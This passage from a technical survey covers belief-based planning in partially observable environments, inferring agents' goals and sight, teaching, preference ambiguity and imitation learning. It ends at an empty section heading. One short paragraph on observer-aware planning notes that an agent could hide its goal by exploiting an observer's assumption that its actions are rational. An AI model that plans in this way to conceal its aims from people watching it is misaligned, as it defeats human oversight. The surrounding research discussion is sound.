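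A model with deterministic transitions can still represent random events. A designer can draw all the random outcomes in advance and store them in a hidden part of the state, where the agent has to guess at them. For a run of 20 steps with one yes-or-no outcome each, this increases the number of states by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. Bork and colleagues note that a POMDP with a random observation function can also be converted into a somewhat larger one with a deterministic function.

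The choice of reward matters more. A reward R(s, a, g) can depend on a part of the present state that the agent can't see. A reward on trajectories can also depend on a past event that the agent never saw and that left no trace in the state. In both cases the agent may not know how much reward it has received. Barry and colleagues state explicitly that in POMDPs generally, the agent knows the rule for rewards but isn't told which rewards it has received. If the environment did show the agent its reward, that number would be an observation and belong in v. For example, a colour-blind agent that saw a reward of 1 on entering cell 5 would know that the key there is red.

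### The reward in the experiments

Grislain and colleagues used a much simpler reward than their definition allows. An agent that opens the door of its goal colour receives

1 − 0.9 × steps / limit,

and an agent that runs out of time receives 0. This is the standard reward in MiniGrid, the software library they used for their grids. The documentation page for Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a MiniGrid task with a single key and door, gives the same formula. Success halfway to the limit is worth 0.55 and success on the last step 0.1, so a late success is always better than a failure. The limit was 121 steps in a grid of 11 × 11 cells and 544 in one of 33 × 33.

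The state shows whether the door is open, so this reward depends on the past only through the number of steps, which an agent can count. The experiments therefore don't test the hardest case the definition covers, in which the reward depends on an event the agent failed to see.

### A belief about the past

In that case, a belief about the present state is no longer enough. Suppose the colour-blind agent has to touch the red key and then return to the door in cell 1. It knows that the keys are in cells 5 and 6, but not which one is red. It might turn back at cell 5 or go on to cell 6 first.

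On its way home through cell 3, the agent has the same belief about the present state whether it turned back at cell 5 or went on to cell 6. It knows that it is in cell 3 and gives each order of the keys a probability of 1/2. If it turned back at cell 5, it has touched the red key with probability 1/2, so its expected reward on reaching the door is 1/2. If it went on to cell 6, it has certainly touched the red key, so its expected reward is 1. A policy that depends only on the belief about the present state can't distinguish the two cases, although in the first the agent might do better to turn round again.

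The missing information is the state of the reward machine, which is u₀ until the agent touches the red key and u₁ afterwards. The agent needs a joint belief b(s, u), the probability that the environment is in state s and the machine in state u:

| | Red in 5, u₀ | Red in 5, u₁ | Red in 6, u₀ | Red in 6, u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned back at cell 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Turned back at cell 6 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

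The agent needs a joint belief about s and u, not a separate belief about each. An agent that turned back at cell 5 would give probability 1/2 to each order of the keys and 1/2 to each machine state. If it then learned that the red key is in cell 5, it should conclude that it has touched the key. It can do so only if it knows how the two uncertainties are connected.

The joint belief follows the usual update. After action a and observation o,

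b′(s′, u′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s, u) / Pr(o | a, b),

where the sum is over all pairs (s, u) for which the step from s to s′ takes the machine from u to u′. The environment and the machine together form a POMDP with a Markov reward, so the earlier proof applies and the agent loses nothing by discarding its observation history. The cost is a longer list of probabilities, with one for each pair (s, u). An agent that may receive a different goal during the run must also keep track of the machine for that goal, because it can't go back and observe the past again.

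### A grip the agent cannot feel

An agent can also use the joint belief to decide how much effort to put into something it can't check. Suppose an agent has to grip a key and take it to a door. Each grip succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the others, but the agent can't tell whether it has worked. Gripping again takes one step and never undoes an earlier success. The agent has only one try at the door, which it reaches at step 10 if it grips once. The limit is 20 steps, and the reward is MiniGrid's.

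Let the environment's state show a successful grip only at the moment it happens, so that the reward machine has to remember it. At the door, the agent's belief about the present state is then the same however often it gripped. Its belief about the machine is not:

| Grips | Probability that one succeeded | Step at the door | Reward if the door opens | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
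| 2 | 0.96 | 11 | 0.505 | 0.485 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 12 | 0.46 | 0.456 |

The agent should grip twice. The second grip raises the probability of success by 0.16, which outweighs the penalty for the extra step, but the third raises it by only 0.032, which does not. If the limit were 200 steps, the penalty per step would be a tenth as large and the agent should grip four times.

An agent that can feel its grip does better, because it leaves as soon as a grip succeeds. It needs 0.25 extra grips on average, so its expected reward is about 0.55 − 0.25 × 0.045 = 0.539. Feeling the grip therefore raises the expected reward by about 0.054. The construction by Bork and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because the agent still has to decide what to do after gripping the key.

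If the designer made "the agent holds the key" a permanent part of the state instead, the ordinary belief would contain the same probabilities as the joint belief.

### Learning what to remember

*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes how to learn a reward machine from recorded observations, actions and rewards. It shows that a reward machine can predict every reward correctly and still leave out something the agent needs to remember.

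Their example is a house with four areas, where the agent sees only which area it is in. It has to fetch a key from one room, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in another room. The smallest reward machine has two states, which record whether the agent has visited the toilet, because nothing else affects the reward for sitting down. But an agent in the corridor also has to know whether it has the key, because otherwise it can't tell whether a step towards the locked room will take it inside.

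Wu and colleagues therefore add a transition machine, which stores the information the agent needs to predict its next observation. The agent chooses its action from the current observation and the states of both machines. Their algorithm starts with a tree of every recorded sequence of events and merges branches as long as the resulting machine is consistent with the data. It learns the transition machine first, adds that machine's state to the recorded observations, and then learns the reward machine. Without this step, the reward machine would also have to account for differences caused by the transitions, such as when a reward depends on entering a room that is sometimes locked.

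On a 4 × 4 grid, the algorithm took 3.9 seconds, while two earlier methods took more than 6,000 seconds and about 5,500 seconds. On a 5 × 5 grid, it took 56 seconds and both earlier methods ran out of time. On a random 25 × 25 grid, it found a transition machine with seven states and a reward machine with two, and an agent that used them learned the optimal policy. When Wu and colleagues left out the transition machine's state while learning the reward machine from 1,000 recorded runs, the reward machine grew to 218 states and the running time rose from seven minutes to more than seven hours.

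The method could not learn the task in which the agent cannot feel the grip. It requires deterministic environments, and the events that drive both machines come from the agent's observations. The agent therefore always knows which states the machines are in and needs no joint belief. With a fixed starting state and no randomness, an agent that knew the rules could calculate the hidden state from its actions. The machines compensate for the agent not knowing the rules. Wu and colleagues leave random environments to future work.

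### Rewards that depend on the belief

An agent that can't see whether it has reached its goal can still be rewarded for making success likely. Lawrence and Mesbah (2025), in *Why Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Works*, use the probability that the next state is the goal, averaged over the belief. With finitely many states this is

r(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) T(s, a, g).

In the row of four cells with the goal in cell 3, the agent's belief after two attempts to go east was 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736 for cells 1 to 4. If a step west fails as often as a step east, its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.736 + 0.1 × 0.164, or about 0.68. Another step east has an expected reward of about 0.22. In a continuous environment, the probability of reaching one exact point is zero, so Lawrence and Mesbah use the probability density at the goal instead.

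Control engineers more often penalize the squared distance to the goal at every step. With that penalty, an agent that starts far away gets a poor score almost regardless of what it does later. With a reward close to 1 near the goal and close to 0 elsewhere, an agent that arrives at step T and stays there earns about γᵀ/(1 − γ), which depends only on how soon it arrives. Lawrence and Mesbah make the comparison precise. If pₜ is the density at the goal for step t, then

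(1 − γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ log pₜ] ≤ log( (1 − γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ pₜ] ).

The left side corresponds to the engineers' objective and the right side to the reward for reaching the goal. A high score on the left guarantees a high score on the right, but not the reverse, because a few steps with pₜ near zero can make the left side very low while barely lowering the right.

They also argue that their reward encourages probing, which means acting to learn about the hidden state. To show this, they write the reward as an average over the next observation, which in the finite case is r(b, a) = Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) Pr(g | b, a, o). But by the law of total probability, this average equals the original reward, so what the agent is about to observe does not change its immediate reward. The incentive to probe comes from the value of the next belief, as in any belief MDP.

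Their experiment used a simulated chemical reactor in which the agent had to keep one concentration at a target value. Two properties of the reactions were unknown, and the measurements were noisy. The agent represented its belief as a set of guesses about the hidden state, called particles. After each action, a program moved every particle according to the model and gave more weight to those that fitted the new measurement. The particles near the target then gave an estimate of the reward.

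Lawrence and Mesbah trained agents under three conditions, using either their own reward or the squared distance, and tested each agent on 1,000 runs. Among agents trained on their reward, those that had trained with unknown reactions and noisy measurements spent more time near the target than those that had trained on a single, fully visible reactor. With the squared distance, the type of training made little difference. However, the score for time near the target was a bell-shaped function of the distance, much like their reward, so the test favoured agents trained on that reward.

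Unlike the reactor's agent, which knew its target value from the start, a robot that has to go to a fridge may not know where the fridge is. In *EpicWorldModel*, Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026) study robots that plan with a neural network that predicts what they will see. A network that makes only one prediction may place the fridge on the right, where it was during training, even in a kitchen where it is on the left. Feng and colleagues train a network to predict many possible futures for the same actions. The planner gives actions a larger bonus the more these futures differ, so the robot tends to look in places it can't predict. Its success rate was up to 22% higher than that of LeWorldModel, which makes single predictions.

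An agent that could solve the belief MDP would not need this bonus. Computing the bonus takes much less computation than an exact solution, but it rewards uncertainty of every kind. The agent can get as large a bonus for a closed cupboard with unknown contents as for the doorway to the room where the fridge is.

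## From 2009: inferring an agent's goal and sight from its behaviour

A goal-conditioned POMDP predicts what an agent with a given goal and observation function will do. Someone watching an agent has the reverse problem of inferring its goal, and sometimes what it can see, from its actions.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people solve this problem by inverse planning. The observer assumes that the agent chooses sensible actions for its goal, calculates how likely the observed actions would be under each possible goal, and applies Bayes' rule:

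P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

The ∝ means the observer still has to rescale the results to sum to 1. The model allows for mistakes by the agent, because otherwise a single wrong step would permanently rule out the true goal. In state s with goal g, the agent takes action a with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a, g)), where −Q is the expected cost of taking a and then continuing to the goal. With a large β the agent almost always takes the best action, and with β = 0 it moves at random.

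### Mazes and food trucks

Baker and colleagues compared this model with human judgements in three experiments, with 16, 16 and 23 participants. In the first, participants watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move through a maze with three marked goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. The animation stopped partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. In the second, they saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, they saw up to four paths to the same place and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point.

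The table gives the correlation between the participants' ratings and each of four models. Three use inverse planning, each with a different definition of a goal. The fourth is a rule of thumb based only on the alien's last move.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
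| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because most paths suggested the same goal throughout. Their predictions differed when the alien walked around the wall even though a gap offered a shorter way to goal B. Its latest moves then fitted A and B equally well, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely, so they had taken the whole path into account.

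No single idea of a goal fits all three experiments. But an observer who allows enough intermediate stops can explain any path, so Baker and colleagues give complicated goals a lower prior probability. A stop then becomes plausible only after a large detour or several paths through the same place.

All these models assume that the agent sees the whole maze, so they can't explain why someone would walk around a building to find out what is behind it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, therefore modelled how people infer an agent's beliefs and desires together. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to explain behaviour by mental states.

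A larger study by Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, uses the example of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. From his office he can see a Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, sees a Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck, although none appears in the scene.

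The student is an agent in a POMDP. The model represents his desires as a number for each truck and his initial belief as a probability distribution over what might be in the far spot. Each step carries a small penalty. The observer considers many combinations of desires and initial beliefs. For each, the observer works out what the student would see and believe at each point on his path and how likely his next step would be.

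Sixteen participants rated the agent's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenes of this kind. In a second experiment, 176 participants saw only the agent's path and had to infer where three food carts were. They knew that the agent preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A and B might be closed. Suppose the agent looks into the north hall, then the west hall, and returns to the north. Most participants concluded that B was in the north, A was in the west but closed, and C was in the east, which matched the model's inference.

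These are the correlations with the participants' ratings for the full model and three simpler ones:

| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The agent already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| A rule based on the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

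The movement rule predicted the belief ratings as well as the full model did. But it needed ten weights fitted to the first experiment and 48 new ones for the second, and it did worse on everything else. A model that leaves out false beliefs or the effort of walking also gets desires wrong (second and third rows). If walking takes no effort, for example, passing the Korean truck is no evidence that the student hoped for something better.

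The correlations measure agreement between the model and people, not whether either is right. The agents were animations, so there were no real beliefs to compare the ratings with. Baker and colleagues left out five scenes in which the path made no sense for a rational agent. The display showed participants which area the agent could see at each step, so they had to infer what it had seen but not how far it could see.

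### When the observer does not know the agent's sight

Grislain and colleagues treat sight as unknown too. Their teaching program, the teacher, starts with a probability b(g, v) for every pair of a goal g and an observation function v that the agent, or learner, might have. It updates these probabilities after each action a:

b′(g, v) ∝ b(g, v) × π̂(a | v(s), g, bᵛ).

Here π̂ is the teacher's model of the learner's policy, v(s) is what a learner with observation function v sees in state s, and bᵛ is the belief that such a learner would have by now. To judge how likely the action was, the teacher must first compute bᵛ for each v by going through the trajectory so far and updating the belief on what v would have revealed.

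A belief does not depend on the goal once the trajectory is fixed, so the teacher needs only one bᵛ for each kind of sight, rather than one for each pair of goal and sight. With four goals and three kinds of sight, it tracks 12 pairs but only three beliefs. It can compute these exactly because it sees the state, knows the learner's initial belief, and considers only deterministic observation functions. If the observations were random, the teacher would also have to average over everything the learner might have seen.

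### Two steps to the right

A small example shows how the update works. An agent stands in the middle of a row of five cells, with a red key two cells to its left and a blue key two cells to its right. It knows there is one key on each side, but not which key is on which side. It can see either one or two cells in each direction. If it can tell which side the key it wants is on, it moves that way with probability 0.9. Otherwise it moves left or right with probability 0.5 each. With a reward of −1 per step, 0.9 corresponds to a β of about 1.1, because a step in the wrong direction makes the walk two steps longer.

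The observer knows where the keys are and initially assigns probability 1/4 to each combination of goal and sight range. The agent then steps right twice. It sees both keys from the start if its range is 2, but neither if its range is 1. In that case, it sees the blue key after one step and can infer that the red one is on the left.

| Goal and sight range | Chance of first step right | Probability after it | Chance of second step right | Probability after it |
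|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, range 2 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| Blue, range 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| Red, range 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Red, range 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The probability that the goal is blue rises from 0.50 to 0.70 and then to 0.95. The probability of range 2 stays at 0.50 after the first step and reaches only 0.62 after the second.

The first step leaves the probability of range 2 unchanged because, averaged over the two goals, both kinds of agent go right half the time. But it links goal and sight. If the agent has range 2, its goal is now blue with probability 0.9, and if it has range 1, the probability is still 0.5. So when the second step confirms that the goal is blue, it also makes range 2 more likely.

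The observer can't learn much more about the agent's sight from this walk. After one step, agents with either sight range know where their key is and behave identically. Even if the observer knew the goal was blue, the probability of range 2 would rise only to 0.64. To learn more, the observer would have to watch the agent somewhere new, where the two sight ranges again lead to different beliefs.

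If the agent steps right and then turns back, the observer assigns a probability of 0.79 to the red goal and 0.74 to range 1, because the most likely explanation is that a short-sighted agent guessed wrong and corrected itself. An observer that assumed range 2 from the start would assign 0.5 to each goal, because it would have to treat one of the two steps as a mistake and couldn't tell which. So an observer can draw worse conclusions about an agent's goal if it ignores the agent's sight.

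### Using the inference to teach

Grislain and colleagues tested their teacher in two of their key-and-door grids. The teacher first watched a learner in the 11 × 11 grid. The learner saw an area of 3 × 3 cells, 5 × 5 cells or the whole grid. When it knew where its key or door was, it took the shortest path there. Otherwise it moved to wherever it would learn most.

The teacher then chose a demonstration in a new grid of 33 × 33 cells, divided into nine rooms. The learner followed the demonstration as if the teacher were steering it, so it saw only what its own sight allowed. Afterwards it returned to the start and looked for its door with the belief it had gained. To show a key to a learner with a narrow view, the teacher has to lead it closer, which takes longer. A demonstration's utility was the learner's reward minus a teaching cost of

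0.6 × length of the demonstration / length of the longest one.

For each available demonstration, the teacher predicted the utility for all 12 pairs of goal and sight, weighted each prediction by the probability it assigned to that pair, and chose the demonstration with the highest average. The experiment had 100 runs for each pair. In one version the teacher had watched the learner's whole run in the small grid, and in the other it had watched only the first ten actions.

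The table gives the average utility for learners with each kind of sight. Two of the teachers infer the learner's goal and sight. One has the learner's true policy. The other assumes only that the learner is rational, meaning that it heads for its key or door once it knows where to go and moves at random until then.

| Teacher | 3 × 3, whole run | 3 × 3, ten actions | 5 × 5, whole run | 5 × 5, ten actions | Sees all, whole run | Sees all, ten actions |
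|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows everything about the learner | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Infers, with the true policy | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Infers, assuming only rationality | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Picks what is best for the average learner | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Shows every key and door | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
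| Guesses a goal and sight at random | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

After watching a whole run, the teacher with the true policy scored 0.64 with the short-sighted learners, close to the 0.65 of a teacher that knew everything. After watching only ten actions, it scored 0.39, which was still better than any teacher that ignored the learner's behaviour. The teacher that assumed only that the learner was rational scored −0.03 after ten actions, meaning that the penalty for its demonstrations exceeded the learner's total gain. At that point, it would have done better with all three kinds of learner by ignoring what it had seen and choosing for the average learner.

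Grislain and colleagues describe a case that explains this failure. A learner with a three-by-three view was looking for the purple key and came close to the yellow one. The teacher that assumed only rationality concluded that the learner wanted the yellow key and could see the whole grid. The teacher with the true policy avoided this mistake, because a learner with that goal and view would have taken a different path. The first teacher usually corrects its mistake later in the run, when the learner picks up a key and reveals its goal.

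Sight is harder to infer, since no single event reveals it. The teacher that knew the learner's true policy ranked the correct sight as most probable in more than 90% of runs, but only after observing about 60% of the run. The teacher that assumed only that the learner was rational needed about 80% of the run and was right about 80% of the time. Loosening that assumption made its inferences worse.

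How useful the inference is depends on how heavily demonstrations are penalised, which the cost factor sets. With no penalty, a teacher can show everything to every learner and needs no model of them. At a cost factor of 0.1 instead of 0.6, the model made little difference, while at 0.8 it was essential for learners with limited sight. The test conditions were also favourable, because the learners were programs that all followed one policy and the teacher's list of possible goals and sights always included the right ones.

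### Learners that look the same

In a second experiment by Grislain and colleagues, the learner plays with a toy that has 20 buttons, three of which make music. All learners have the same goal and sight, but different initial beliefs. Some expect exactly one musical button, some two and some three, and some have no idea how many there are. A learner presses buttons at random until it is certain which ones make music, and then presses only those.

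A learner that expects one musical button stops exploring as soon as it finds one, so the teacher can recognise it. But a learner that expects three and a learner that has no idea how many there are can both still be pressing buttons at random after the 40 actions the teacher observes. The teacher then can't give either a probability above 0.5.

It has to choose a demonstration for a new toy anyway. The learner will press one button and earn 1 if it makes music, and each button in the demonstration costs 0.03. Showing the three musical buttons is enough for a learner that expects three. A learner with no idea remains unsure about the other 17 and presses a random button, which makes music with probability 3/20. If the two learners are equally likely, the expected utilities are

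- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.15 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.485 for showing the three musical buttons;
- 1 − 20 × 0.03 = 0.4 for showing all 20.

The teacher therefore shows three, and the learner that doesn't know how many to expect gets a utility of only 0.06 when 0.4 was possible. More observation would help in this case. A learner that expects three will eventually find them all and stop exploring, while one that doesn't know how many to expect will continue until it has tried every button.

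### When no amount of watching is enough

Different explanations of behaviour can predict the same actions in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and errors. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's actual policy π if p(R) = π. A planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π forms a compatible pair with every reward function. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

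Suppose an agent in the row of five cells always walks right to the blue key. At least five explanations fit:

| What the agent wants | How it chooses its actions | How to help it |
|---|---|---|
| The blue key | It takes the shortest path | Hand it the blue key |
| To stay away from the blue key | It always does the opposite of what would achieve this | Take the blue key away |
| Nothing | It walks right out of habit | No help needed |
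| To make exactly the moves it makes | It takes whatever action pays most at once | Let it walk |
| The red key | It takes the shortest path but mistakes blue for red | Hand it the red key |

The competing explanations assign the same probability to any given action, so under Bayes' rule the observer's relative confidence in them never changes, however long it watches. Asking the agent doesn't solve the problem in principle, because its answer is another action that the observer can explain by assuming a suitable planner.

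Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish this from two more familiar kinds of ambiguity. Doubling all rewards, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, so it doesn't matter which version the observer infers. Two goals that lead to the same behaviour in one environment may lead to different behaviour in another, so watching the agent elsewhere can help. When the planner is unknown, the ambiguity does matter, and watching the agent elsewhere doesn't resolve it. Whatever a helper then does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

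The usual answer to such problems is Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue that this doesn't help. Take any sensible pair (p, R) and define −p as the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. The new pair has the opposite goal, but its program is hardly longer because it adds only two minus signs. The third and fourth explanations in the table are also short once we have written down the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann expect them to be simpler than any account that people would find reasonable, because that account must also specify which actions are mistakes.

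Scientists don't worry that anyone can add two minus signs that cancel out to any theory, and the choice between the two versions usually has no consequences in science. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, points out that when theories make identical predictions, their relative probability is irrelevant for prediction. But a helper has to act on the goal itself, and the first two rows of the table call for opposite actions. A strict preference for the shortest theory would exclude the extra minus signs, but a difference of a few symbols, which may depend on the programming language, is a weak reason to choose one goal over the other.

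Another objection is that the reasonable account may not be more complicated. The shortest description of a chess program's moves in every position probably states that it tries to win and how it searches, rather than listing the moves. If human behaviour is similar, the simplest description of a person's policy already contains their goals. This is a serious gap in the argument for the strict ranking. Occam's razor still fails, though, because one can use that same short description to generate the policy and add that the person wants nothing. At best, the two accounts are equally simple to within a few symbols.

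The observer therefore needs an assumption about how the agent plans, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree that one can be added. They call it a normative assumption because observation alone can't justify it. They also note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions. The food-truck experiments suggest that people assume others take short paths, remember what they have seen, and go out of their way only for something they want more. Shared assumptions can still be false, and Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect more rationality from others than is warranted.

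Grislain and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the teacher a planner in advance, but this approach works only as well as the planner fits the learner.

### Goal recognition

Computer scientists have worked on the same task, which they call goal recognition, since the 1980s. Early programs compared an agent's actions with a library of known plans. From 2009, Ramírez and Geffner instead ran a planning program for each possible goal and checked which plans fitted the observed actions.

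Most of these programs watch the agent all the time and have no other tasks. In *Active Goal Recognition*, Amato and Baisero (2019) consider an observer whose own tasks are delayed when it watches. In their example, a robot has to clean a bathroom, fetch food, and open the right door for a person who is about to leave. They model the robot's problem as a POMDP in which each state consists of the robot's situation, the person's situation and the person's goal. The robot can work on its own tasks, look at the person, or commit to a guess about the goal. Because the goal is a hidden part of the state that never changes, a robot following an optimal policy looks only when the information is worth the delay.

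The list of possible goals may also change from one occasion to the next, and a program that has learned a separate policy for each goal must then start training again. Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky (2026), in *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning*, instead train one goal-conditioned policy for a range of goals in advance. When a new list of goals arrives, the program compares the agent's actions with what the policy would do for each goal and picks the closest match. For a simulated robot arm, this worked without any further training. A second version handles new environments, such as mazes with different walls, by taking a policy trained on many environments and training it a little more on the new one. Both versions adapted much faster than earlier methods.

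Their definition of the problem includes states, actions and transition probabilities, but no observation function for the agent being watched. A program built on it can recognise many more goals than the teacher in Grislain and colleagues' work can, but it can't represent the student who walks around a building because he can't see what is behind it.

The agent may also know that someone is watching. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) studies an agent that wants to make its goal clear to an observer who sees only part of what it does. The agent assumes that the observer uses inverse planning, as in the 2009 model, and knows what the observer has seen, so it can calculate the observer's belief b. Its problem then becomes an ordinary MDP whose states are pairs (s, b) and whose reward depends on b.

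In one example, the agent avoids a cell because walking through it would make the observer suspect the wrong goal. In another, it takes a longer path where the observer is more likely to see it. An observer that doesn't expect this might think the agent taking the detour has a different goal or poor sight. An agent that wants to hide its goal can plan in the same way, exploiting the observer's assumption that each action is a sensible step towards the goal.

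## From 2019: learning from or judging an agent that sees more

Someone who watches an agent may want to do more than infer its goal. A learner may want to copy the agent, and a rater may have to judge how well it did. Both can make systematic mistakes if the agent sees more than they do.

Imitation learning trains a program on an expert's actions. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), Weihs, Jain and colleagues point out that most methods assume the expert and the learner see the same state. But the expert is often a program that sees more, because engineers can give it a simulator's complete map and have it compute the shortest path. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine describe how a learner can mistake an effect of the expert's action for its cause, for example by learning to brake whenever the brake light is on.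 If only the expert saw the real cause, the learner's recordings don't contain it.

### Two doors and a sign

Suppose again that a prize of 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and an agent may open only one. This time a sign shows which door it is, but reading the sign reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The demonstrator already knows the right door, so it always earns 1 and never reads the sign.

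The demonstrator opens the left door in half of the recordings and the right door in the other half, and the learner can see nothing beforehand that distinguishes the two cases. The learner therefore opens each door with probability 1/2 and earns 0.5 on average, while an agent that reads the sign earns 0.9.

More demonstrations don't help. They only bring the learner's estimate closer to 1/2, which is already the correct frequency, and none of them shows anyone reading the sign. Weihs and colleagues prove the general result. If h is everything the learner has observed so far, perfect imitation gives

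π_copy(a | h) = Σₛ P(s | h) π_teacher(a | s),

where P(s | h) is the share of state s among the training situations that look like h to the learner. The learner averages over whatever the teacher knows and it doesn't. Weihs and colleagues call the resulting difference between the two policies the imitation gap.

The gap depends on both agents' sight. In another of their examples, an agent stands in the middle of a row of nine cells, and its goal is at one of the two ends. The teacher sees the whole row and names the best move in every position the learner reaches. A learner that sees only one cell in each direction should choose a direction, walk until it sees the end of the row, and turn round if the goal is not there. A copier instead moves left or right at random until it sees an end, because the teacher's advice is "left" half the time and "right" half the time. These are the average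 numbers of steps to the goal:

| Learner's sight range | Best policy | Copier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 13 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

With a range of 3, the copier sees an end after its first step, so the random choice puts it at no extra disadvantage. Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version in which they also varied how far the teacher could see. Learners did nearly as well as possible when the teacher saw as far as they did. They did much worse when it saw even a little further, so a teacher that sees less can be better to copy.

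Copying is safe if the learner's observations always determine what the expert would do. Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, call this condition identifiability. They prove that when it holds, a sufficiently flexible learner with exact training ends up with an optimal policy. The two-door problem would meet the condition if the sign were in plain view and the learner could read it without a penalty. Warrington and colleagues expect few real problems to meet it.

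### An agent's own actions are not evidence

Suppose the learner in the row of nine cells trains only on complete recordings of the teacher's walks. Every recorded walk that starts with a step to the right has its goal on the right. The learner chooses its first step at random, but if it goes right, it becomes certain that the goal is on the right. It keeps going, and half the time it arrives at the wrong end, in a situation that no recording contains.

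Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a self-delusion. An observer who infers what an agent knows from its behaviour is right to treat each action as evidence. An agent that applies the same rule to its own actions is wrong, because it chose them without that knowledge. Let θ be what the expert knew, a the action and o its result. The two correct updates are

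- P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a) after watching the expert act;
- P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a) after acting oneself.

The notation do(a) means the agent chose a without knowing θ. The factor P(a | θ) drops out, so the agent learns from the result of its action but not from its choice of a.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a slot machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with 0.1. Suppose a copier that doesn't know the best arm pulls arm 3:

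| Probability that arm 3 is the best | Own pull treated as evidence | Correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After the pull, if it pays nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| After the pull, if it pays out | 0.82 | 0.43 |

The deluded agent becomes more confident in arm 3 even when the arm gives no reward. It treats its own pull as evidence for the arm by a factor of six, and the lack of reward as evidence against it by a factor of only three. In three simulated runs of 20 pulls, agents that made this mistake tended to repeat their early choices, and two of them settled on a wrong arm. All three agents that used the correct update moved towards the best arm.

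More recordings don't remove the delusion. To learn what to do after a wrong first step, the learner needs to see how an expert with the same θ would continue, but an expert who knows θ never takes that step. The learner can't use another recording that starts with the same step, because that recording may come from a different θ. Ortega and colleagues conclude that the learner needs either assumptions about what the expert might have known or an expert who, after the learner acts, reveals what they would have done at that point.

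This removes the delusion, but it doesn't teach the learner to read the sign, because an expert who knows the right door always recommends opening it. The learner learns to act as if it had guessed θ at random and believed the guess, so it still earns 0.5 if it has only one try.

Goal-conditioned agents can make the same mistake. One way to build such an agent is to train a model on recorded trajectories, then have it predict actions conditioned on the run ending in success. Suppose the recordings come from people who either took a certain reward of 0.9 or guessed which door hid a prize worth 1. Conditioned on a reward of 1, the model always guesses a door, because everyone who got 1 had guessed. It treats the goal as evidence about where the prize is, although choosing a goal doesn't change the prize's location.

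Language models also generate text and then read it back. Douglas et al. (2024) describe a related problem, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. A model that predicts actions one at a time may choose its current action as if a less capable agent would choose the later ones, which makes it too cautious. Training the model again on its own actions and their results corrects both this incoherence and the delusion. Ortega et al. add that the delusion matters little where the observations already reveal most of what the expert knew.

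### Changing how the learner is trained

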